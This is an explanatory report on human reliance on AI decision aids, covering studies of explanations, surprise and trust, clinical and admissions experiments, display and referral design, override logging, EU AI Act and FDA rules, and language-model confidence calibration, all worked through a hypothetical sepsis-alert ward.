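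After each applicant, participants reported whether the algorithm had returned a value they expected and how much they trusted it. Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 for right scores and 2.53 for wrong ones, and violated expectations statistically accounted for the entire difference. Wrong scores also increased the distance between the algorithm's scores and participants' ratings by 12.3 points, but violated expectations accounted for only 5.3 of those points.

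That breakdown is less certain than the averages. Participants reported their surprise and their trust at the same time, with one question each, so the data can't establish that surprise caused the loss of trust. The researchers had also preregistered a different model and made surprise central only afterward.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart for each applicant, showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. The charts for wrong scores were also wrong. One showed a final grade greatly lowering an applicant's score, even though the CV showed that the grade was above average. Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those without, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected contradictions between chart and CV to expose the errors. The charts made little difference to how people treated the right scores.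 They made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but did not make the wrong scores more surprising.

This effect of explanations was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and moving away from a wrong score. It also came from an exploratory analysis, so it needed support from other experiments.

In this study, surprise was a useful sign of error because the researchers had made the surprising scores wrong. The nurse doesn't know whether a surprising score is wrong. Of the 50 earlier patients who scored 0.40 without worrying the nurse, 11 developed sepsis. A nurse who treated surprise as proof of a faulty score would have dismissed the score for all 11.

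### Medical students and fluent reasons

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more money the more points they put on the right drug.

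The advice was right for 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on a similar test on their own. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the top two with a probability for each. Half of each group also read the model's reasons.

The table shows the average final probability students gave the right drug. The figures come from Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the same study.

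| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The table's changes of 6.3 and 4.9 points also appear in the later version, but the draft's abstract gives them as 4.3 and 4.6. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any system that was right more than 44% of the time.

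That threshold rises when the operator and the model disagree, which is when an output is unexpected. The draft also divides the results by whether the student's first answer was right:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 points |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 points |

When the model and the operator disagree and only one is right, an explanation helps about as much if the model is right as it hurts if the model is wrong. It therefore helps on balance only if the model is right in at least half of these cases. A hospital can check this by counting how often the model was right in past disagreements, but it can't tell from the model's overall accuracy.

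The wrong advice misled students more than the explanations did. On questions where the advice was wrong, students whose first answer was right initially gave the right drug a probability of about 80%. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered this to 36%, and reading the explanation lowered it by a further 14 percentage points.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the effect to fluency. A language model writes equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers, and readers mistake persuasiveness for accuracy. To measure this, they calculated how accurate students must have believed the advice to be. A student who initially gave each drug a 20% probability should have raised the recommended one to about 73%. With explanations, students acted as if the advice were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were already 84% and 76%,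 so explanations added only 3 or 4 percentage points to existing overconfidence.

When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced performance by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it did not. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse, although they might have been expected to protect readers by showing that the advice was uncertain.

The draft's averages support a milder conclusion. With wrong advice and no explanation, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. Students who saw probabilities still did better, but explanations cut their advantage by almost half, from 7.8 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference between 6.6 and 3.1 is also barely larger than its standard error, so it may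 be due to chance.

A smaller trial found an even worse balance of benefit and harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

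### Doctors and the public

Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead than lay people. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. Participants saw an AI prediction alone or with one of several kinds of explanation, including heat maps, similar images and a language model's reasoning. The language model's reasoning made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The physicians benefited from it whether the AI was right or wrong.

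Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that physicians in the study did best when they saw only the prediction. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and the people who performed worst without AI deferred to it most. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks clinicians check the AI's reasons against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use those reasons to form their first opinion.

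The two groups also did different tasks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, so the AI's answer could resolve the whole task. Physicians listed possible diagnoses, so the AI's answer could only contribute to the list. The physicians' resistance was also limited, since Xu and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion came first, both groups had worse outcomes on the cases it got wrong.

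### When two models score the same applicant

Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, but the difference matters only if it affects the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 19,545 real applications to a selective US university.

The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Their AUCs on earlier applications were 0.87 and 0.88, but the models gave 73% of the new applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Deliberately showing officers a worse score would have been unethical, but neither model was clearly inferior.

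Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wider gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. The average effect was also close to zero among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a realistic chance of admission.

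The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so a one-point effect would still have raised a typical applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment therefore can't exclude an effect that an applicant would care about.

In this study, the arbitrary differences in the scores did not appear to affect the officers' decisions. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but ignored small differences, and the results fit both explanations. The distinction would matter in a hospital, because a nurse who ignored every score would never be misled by a random seed but would also miss every correct warning.

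The university's procedure probably helped, because the score was a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, no cut-off applied, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. The ward's alert has a cut-off, so even a small arbitrary difference between models could change whether the nurse gets an alert.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Nurse A made more correct decisions than either she or the model would have made alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*, and it is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the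 AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed.

Nurse B is therefore the more typical case. The formula for the two nurses shows why beating a good model is hard. Nurse B accepts only half of the model's useful corrections, so even if she resisted all of its wrong advice, she would be right about 80 patients, the same number as the model. To do better, she has to accept more of its corrections. If she still resisted only 30% of its wrong advice, she would have to accept at least 18 of the 20 useful corrections.

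Research on clinicians has produced similar findings. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but full complementarity is uncommon. Their own review covers 140 studies, about 86% of which reported favourable results. These findings are compatible because a favourable result usually meant that clinicians did better with AI than without it. Of 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how well the AI did alone. The other 31 don't show whether clinicians improved on the AI's answers.

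### The cost of checking

Explanations have also helped people resist wrong advice. Strong and colleagues found 53 healthcare studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits and 22 found problems with some formats, so at least seven found both. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations that set out a deductive argument improved reliance, while similar examples and lists of influential features had no effect.

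In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of an AI system, with or without an explanation of each recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and a stronger feeling that the system was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more such switches. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between perceived transparency, trust, responsibility and switching are correlational.

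According to one theory, which explains some of the mixed results, people decide, often without much thought, whether checking the advice is worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if checking the advice with its help takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 using mazes for which an AI system suggested an exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. This advantage shrank when the explanation was hard to follow.

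The stakes also affect whether people accept bad advice. Raees and Papangelis explain that people are less likely to accept it about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet, because a mistake in the email would have worse consequences for them.

Suppose one in ten of the ward's scores is wrong and acting on a wrong score wastes an hour of staff time. The expected waste is six minutes per score, so a check that takes longer than that isn't worth making just to save time. Going through the whole record takes ten minutes, and a busy nurse will reasonably skip it. If an explanation lists a breathing rate of 22 as a large contributor to the score, the nurse can count the patient's breaths again in one minute. That is worthwhile if it catches more than a sixth of the wrong scores.

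On this account, the charts in the hiring experiment failed because finding the mistake in a chart meant comparing five features with the CV, which was most of the work of rating the applicant. The medical students faced a harder problem. In one question, a heart patient had both high cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of blood fat. The AI gave a 70% probability to a drug that mainly treats high cholesterol and 30% to one that mainly treats high triglycerides, and its reasons cited the patient's actual results. A student could check those results in seconds but would still need to know which problem to treat first, which was what the question tested.

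The account doesn't explain all of the evidence. It implies that people who find an explanation too much trouble to check will ignore it and do as well as they would have without one. In both experiments they instead followed wrong advice more closely, which suggests that people are persuaded even by explanations they haven't checked. Accuracy also matters, since an inaccurate explanation could send the nurse to recheck the wrong input. Even with an accurate explanation, the nurse can recount the breaths at the bedside but can't verify the 0.40 itself, which would mean checking the outcomes of a hundred similar patients.

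### From volunteers to trained staff

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not do the job being studied. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI system. Participants in the hiring study took about 13 minutes on average, were not accountable to any applicant, and never learned how often the algorithm was right.

Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Recruiting experience made no detectable difference in the hiring study, and the medical students were only a few years from treating patients. But the physicians in the skin study and the admissions officers were much harder to sway. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They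 also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

The error rate also differs between these experiments and a ward. The students received wrong advice about a quarter of the time, so following it was usually wise, and their typical mistake was to rely on it too much. On the invented ward, where most alerts are false, nurses may be more likely to dismiss a correct warning than to act on a wrong one. The hospital therefore can't infer from volunteers' over-reliance which error its own nurses make. To find out, it would have to record the nurses' judgements before and after they see the score and compare both with what happened to the patients.

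## Designing the display and the procedure

To record nurses' judgements before and after they see a score, a hospital has to build that step into its software and routine. Most other measures that might help with a surprising score of 0.40 also have to be built in. Someone has to decide what the screen shows, in what order, and who does what next. Each choice requires staff time or computing, and little evidence supports several of them.

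### What the screen shows

The ward's screen could replace "0.40" with a sentence: "Of 100 patients with this score, about 40 develop sepsis within 24 hours. The ward average is 2." Unlike the number alone, this states the event and the period. Counts of people are also easier to reason with. In 1998, the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems much like working out how many of the ward's alerts are true. The doctors solved 10% of them when the figures were percentages and 46% when the same figures were counts of patients. The nurse would probably gain less, because the nurse reads one finished number instead of combining three. The sentence is easy to display, but the hospital must check it against outcomes first. It would be false at the second hospital, where only 25 in 100 such patients developed sepsis.

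Showing a range takes more computation, because the hospital has to run five models for every patient to add "five versions of the model gave between 15 and 65 in 100". In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that a numerical range around a published figure lowered trust only slightly, which may reassure developers who fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the operator's trust. Those figures were facts in the news, such as unemployment, so a nurse might react differently to a range for a patient. The nurse may also take a narrow range as proof of accuracy when all five versions share a mistake.

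Software can also mark the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested two kinds of marked error on 130 people recruited online. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check a model's labels on 15 animal pictures and correct the wrong ones. Each round had five wrong labels, all marked with a yellow border for low confidence. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, the only animals the model was trained on, while the other half saw errors on squirrels and other small mammals.

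| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Rating of how clear the model's workings were, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

People found the model easier to understand when its errors had an obvious cause, but they corrected slightly fewer of them. Harris and colleagues suspect complacency but concede that such a small difference could be due to chance. Since every participant saw the yellow borders, the experiment can't show whether marking errors helps. The borders also marked every error, which no hospital can expect. A ward that marks doubtful scores should give the reason, such as "few similar patients in the training data", and tell nurses that an unmarked score can still be wrong.

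### Recommending an action

A screen can also say what to do about a probability. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied this for security analysts, who decide whether to investigate or close alerts about possible network attacks. No people took part. The researchers represented each display by a fixed rule that a simulated analyst followed, and applied the rules to the outputs of two models:

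| Display | Simulated analyst investigates at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, logistic regression | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 27,400 | 12,959 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected confidence | 70% | 32,490 | 27,509 | 9,285 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence, uncertainty mark and recommendation | 9.09% | 2,286 | 77 | 20,396 | 18,007 |

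The 9.09% comes from assuming that a missed attack causes ten times the loss of a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.0909. Under this assumption, the last display reduced the total loss by 83% for one model and 93% for the other, compared with showing only a label.

Most of that gain comes from the lower threshold. An analyst who investigates at 9% will miss fewer attacks than one who waits for 50% or 70%, whatever the screen looks like. The uncertainty mark told the simulated analyst to investigate alerts between 45% and 55%, which changed nothing because those alerts were already above 9%. The simulation is a good argument for choosing the threshold from the costs and printing it on the screen. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned, but not run, a 40-person study of whether real analysts would follow the threshold.

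### A dashboard or a conversation

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 57 people who had some experience with AI but were not required to be drone operators. Each participant reviewed 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones, of which the detection model had classified 14 correctly and 6 incorrectly. One group saw only the model's verdict. Another could open a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs. The third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations.

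| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the model when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces helped overall, but someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, and participants using the conversation scored barely higher. When the model contradicted their correct answers, they abandoned nearly nine in ten of them. They still rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90).

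The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the difference between either one and the verdict alone. Nguyen and colleagues also chose alerts for which the model's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, which made wrong verdicts harder to spot. Still, the results support putting a short fixed explanation on the ward's main screen, with the raw readings beside it. A chat window would cost more to build, and it added no accuracy in this experiment.

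### Recording the nurse's view first

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Several radiologists said they already read the X-ray and settle on a preliminary diagnosis before they open the AI's findings, then go back to the X-ray to compare. Many wanted to switch the AI's marks on and off so they could see the plain image first.

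Interviews can't show that this routine improves diagnosis, but in the skin-image study by Xu and colleagues, showing the AI's suggestion first made its errors more harmful. The hospital also needs the earlier judgement so it can compare past disagreements with outcomes.

A sepsis alert shouldn't be delayed because a busy nurse hasn't answered a question. The ward can ask nurses to tap "worried" or "not worried" at each routine round of observations, so that their view is usually on record before an alert fires. If it isn't, the software can prompt the nurse for one and show the alert after two minutes even if the nurse hasn't answered.

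### Forcing a second look

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision, for example by making the person wait or answer a question before going on. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that these interruptions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

It may help to interrupt people only when they need it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patient cases, with 30 questions or cases per person. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, whose calibrated version was right 71% of the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses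 when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what the AI did at those extremes:

- When trust was above 8, a brief account of why the advice might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10–23%.
- When trust was above 8, a 10-second wait before the final answer also reduced over-reliance. They tested this only on lay people.
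- When trust was below 5, reasons in support of the advice reduced wrongful rejections by 13–31%.
- When trust was below 5, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", with no extra computation behind it, did not help.

Showing the explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A ward can't copy the method directly, because nurses won't rate their trust after every score and the researchers couldn't estimate it reliably from behaviour alone. The ward could instead use disagreement as the trigger. If a nurse has tapped "not worried" and the alert fires, the screen would prompt the nurse to count the patient's breaths again. This seems more useful than simply making the nurse wait, since the new count can reveal a wrong input, but nobody has tested it on a ward.

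The time required depends on how often the question appears. At the alert's assumed accuracy, 114 of every 1,000 patients trigger it, so a one-minute check for each would take nurses less than two hours in total. The software must therefore show the question once per patient rather than every 15 minutes. One of the AI experts in Thailand warned that "even one extra click is not okay" in a task that doctors repeat a hundred times.

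### When to refer and when to abstain

If neither the nurse's judgment nor the model's output settles the matter, the nurse can refer the patient to a colleague. The software can also *abstain*, meaning it withholds its recommendation and passes the case to a person. Both are worthwhile when a wrong decision would do more harm, on average, than the referral.

Take the treatment that the ward would start only above a 30% risk. Suppose a missed case costs 70 units and an unnecessary treatment costs 30, which gives that threshold. Asking a senior doctor to examine the patient costs 6, including the delay. If the probability of sepsis is p, the expected costs are:

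- Treat now: (1 − p) × 30
- Hold off: p × 70
- Refer: 6

Referral is the cheapest option when:

6/70 < p < 1 − 6/30

If a missed case costs about 11 times as much as a referral, and a false alarm about 5 times as much, referral has the lowest expected cost when the predicted probability is between about 0.09 and 0.80. In general, the lower limit is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a missed case, and the upper limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a referral to the cost of a false alarm.

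| Probability used | Treat now | Hold off | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, from the model alone | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| 0.22, with the nurse's view included | 23.4 | 15.4 | 6 |

The nurse's view reverses the choice between treating and holding off, but referral is better than either. At night, when one doctor covers the whole building, the loss from a referral might be 20. Referral would then be worthwhile only at probabilities between 0.29 and 0.33, and it would never be worthwhile if the loss were above 21.

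The calculation assumes that the senior doctor makes no mistakes. If the doctor's errors add an average loss of 5 units per referral, the total loss for a daytime referral is 11, and the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.63. The calculation also assumes that the probability is calibrated. When a patient is unlike any in the training data, the probability may be too unreliable for this rule, and the software should abstain for that reason alone.

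A system can learn from past cases when to hand a decision to a person. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested such a system on records from UK breast screening, where two people normally read each scan. It deferred to clinicians when their past results suggested they would do better than the AI. Compared with the usual double reading, it would have cut false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. The study calculated these figures from old records, so they do not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the deferred cases.

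When a model abstains on a hospital ward, the screen should show "no reliable score" and name the person who will examine the patient, because a nurse may read a blank screen as an all-clear. That person should form an opinion before hearing the score or the nurse's view, because hearing either first may lead them to repeat it.

### Practising on known failures

People check software's output more thoroughly after experiencing its mistakes than after only being warned about them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely.

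The ward could build its practice cases from old records with known outcomes. Nurses would record their own assessment of each patient, see the score, decide what to do, and then learn what happened. If every surprising score in the set were a false alarm, nurses would learn to dismiss surprising scores. So of every 20 practice patients who scored 0.40 but did not worry a nurse, four or five should be patients who developed sepsis. Nurses should also get feedback on their decisions across the whole set, since a sensible decision about one patient can still turn out badly.

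The radiologists in Thailand said they had learned over time which findings their software often got wrong. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate model can make a person and an AI perform worse together if it makes new errors in cases where the person has learned to trust the AI. Before an update, the hospital should run both versions on the same recent patients, tell nurses which kinds of patient will score differently, and replace the affected practice cases. Each update then requires some developer time and a short session for every nurse.

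### What an override log must hold

A log that records only "alert dismissed" can't show later who was right. For the ward patient, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.40 at 14:15, with the explanation shown |
| Version | Model 2.3, alert threshold 0.05 |
| Inputs | Every value the model received, with its unit and time |
| Nurse's estimate | "Not worried", entered at 14:05 |
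| Action and reason | Doctor called at 14:25; no treatment; patient looks well and breathing rate is 16 on recount |
| Outcome | No sepsis within 24 hours; no antibiotics given in that time |

The software can fill in everything except the nurse's estimate and the reason. It should also log the cases in which the nurse agreed, so the hospital can compare them with the overrides. The reason needs to be quick to enter but more informative than "right" or "wrong", which the AI experts in Thailand considered too little information to improve a model.

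Developers may want to retrain the model on these overrides as if each were a correction. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, explain why that can go wrong. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, according to a review they cite, and they do so for five kinds of reason:

- They know something about the patient that the record lacks.
- They have the same information and judge it differently.
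- They agree but have no time or staff to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- They lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

Operators may reject advice for reasons other than thinking it is wrong. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 doctors whose software recommends a heart-failure drug, 35 of whom decline because they are unsure how to start it. A model that learned from those refusals would stop recommending a drug that the patients need. Agreement can be equally uninformative when an operator accepts nearly everything. Singh and colleagues work for a company that is developing such a system, and they have not yet published results for it.

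The label has to come from what happened to the patient, allowing for any treatment, and not from a clinical judgement, however considered. If a developer entered "no sepsis" for every patient who scored 0.40 but did not worry the nurse, the model would learn that a group with a 22% risk of sepsis had no risk.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools that assess job applicants or the risk of reoffending. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, detect "unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system (text published by activeMind.legal). Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret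 its output. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the four articles' wording alone but postponed them:

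| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis model will usually fall under the later date. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements there, including those on oversight. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Organisations must already support their staff's knowledge of AI, although the amended version of this duty does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

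The Act leaves the design of the display open. Technical standards should eventually fill in some detail, but only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates. The Act's wording on automation bias is also weak. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, so an operator can be aware of it and still follow a wrong score. A hospital that wants to reduce the bias also needs the changes in sequence and the forced checks.

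In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals review the basis of a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2022 treated time-critical alarms, including those for sepsis, as devices. The FDA's January 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A vendor still should not assume that a sepsis alert is exempt, because a nurse who has to respond within minutes can't review the basis of the 0.40 output.

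### A procedure for a surprising score

The ward's 5% threshold already implies that an unnecessary check is far less harmful than a missed case. So while a score is unresolved, anyone on the ward may add a check, but only a doctor who has examined the patient may remove one. The times below are examples for the hospital to adjust.

1. The nurse goes to the patient at once. If the patient looks ill, the nurse calls for urgent help and leaves the score for later.
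2. The nurse confirms that "worried" or "not worried" is on record from before the alert, then opens the explanation.
3. Within five minutes, the nurse checks the patient's name and the inputs that contributed most, and recounts or repeats whatever is quick to measure.
4. If an input was wrong, the nurse corrects it and the software recomputes the score. If the new score is below the threshold and the patient looks well, normal care resumes and the log entry goes to the developers.
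5. If the score stands, or the software has abstained, the nurse calls the doctor, who examines the patient within 30 minutes and only then hears the score and the nurse's view.
6. The doctor treats, orders a test, or sets a time for the next examination. If the doctor and nurse still disagree, they call a senior colleague.
7. The alert stays open until a doctor closes it with a reason. The software adds the outcome to the log after 24 hours.
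8. The developers look for the cause the same day if several patients are affected, and otherwise within a week. Each month, the hospital compares outcomes with scores, using tests that allow for repeated checking.

| Person | May do while the score is unresolved | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Observe the patient more often, repeat measurements, call a doctor | Close the alert or reduce observations |
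| Doctor | Start, withhold or stop treatment after examining the patient | Treat, or cancel treatment, on the score alone |
| Developer | Trace the inputs and rerun the model on a copy of the record | Change the live model for one patient |
| Senior clinician in charge of the system | Suspend the model on the ward and return to the previous screening routine | Leave the ward without any screening |

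## Language models: stated confidence and stated reasons

Suppose the ward replaces its sepsis model with a language model, a program trained to predict text. It reads a patient's record and writes that the risk of sepsis within 24 hours is 40%, because the lactate and breathing rate are high and a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The model produced the 40% as text, in the same way as the words around it, even though the output looks like the old score with an explanation attached.

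### What the model's own probabilities describe

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

If the model gives the token "40" a probability of 0.7, 0.7 is the chance that the text continues with "40". It is neither the patient's risk nor the chance that a risk estimate of 40% is correct.

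Longer answers also get lower probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so researchers often correct for length by taking a root, here the tenth, which gives 0.9 again. This correction does not help when several wordings share one meaning. If "pneumonia" and "a chest infection" each have a probability of 0.4, neither looks likely, although their combined probability is 0.8.

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same record can produce 40% on one run and 25% on the next, whereas the old sepsis model would have returned 0.40 both times.

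### Reading a probability or asking for one

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single word. The hospital could ask the model whether the patient will develop sepsis and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If they are 0.36 and 0.54, with the rest on other words, the share of their combined probability on "yes" is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40.

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, and fine-tuning can distort them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning them to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes their calibration worse, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4 in 2023.

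Operators can also ask the model how sure it is, which works with any service. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same 554 answers from GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. The token probabilities averaged 0.97, while the model's stated confidence averaged 0.55, close to the actual accuracy. Both ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.64 for the token probabilities and 0.65 for stated confidence. Recalibrating the token probabilities worked about as well as asking the model.

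### Ten answers, three meanings

A hospital can also ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Say it asks for the most likely source of the patient's infection and gets ten differently worded answers:

| Meaning | Typical wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | "Pneumonia", "a chest infection" | 6 |
| Urinary tract | "A kidney infection", "the urine" | 3 |
| Drip line | "An infected cannula" | 1 |

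*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the meaning groups, ignoring the wording:

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.3 bits

The entropy would be 0 bits if all ten answers meant pneumonia, and 1.58 bits if the three groups were equally common. Software that treated every wording as a separate answer would report 3.32 bits in either case.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the method in 2023. Another language model typically groups the answers by judging whether two answers imply each other. The result depends on how strict that model is. If it split the six lung answers into four for pneumonia and two for a milder chest infection, the entropy would rise to 1.85 bits. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call grouping by meaning a starting point, since researchers have no standard way to measure confidence in free text.

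The 6 in 10 is how often the model gives that answer, which may differ from how often the answer is right. It is also a rough estimate, since six out of ten is compatible with a true share from 31% to 83%. Entropy can be high because the question has several good answers, as "Which drugs could cause this rash?" does, and it can be low because the model makes the same mistake every time, just as the members of an ensemble can share an error.

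### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most tests ask a model for an answer and for the chance that the answer is right. The results vary widely.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

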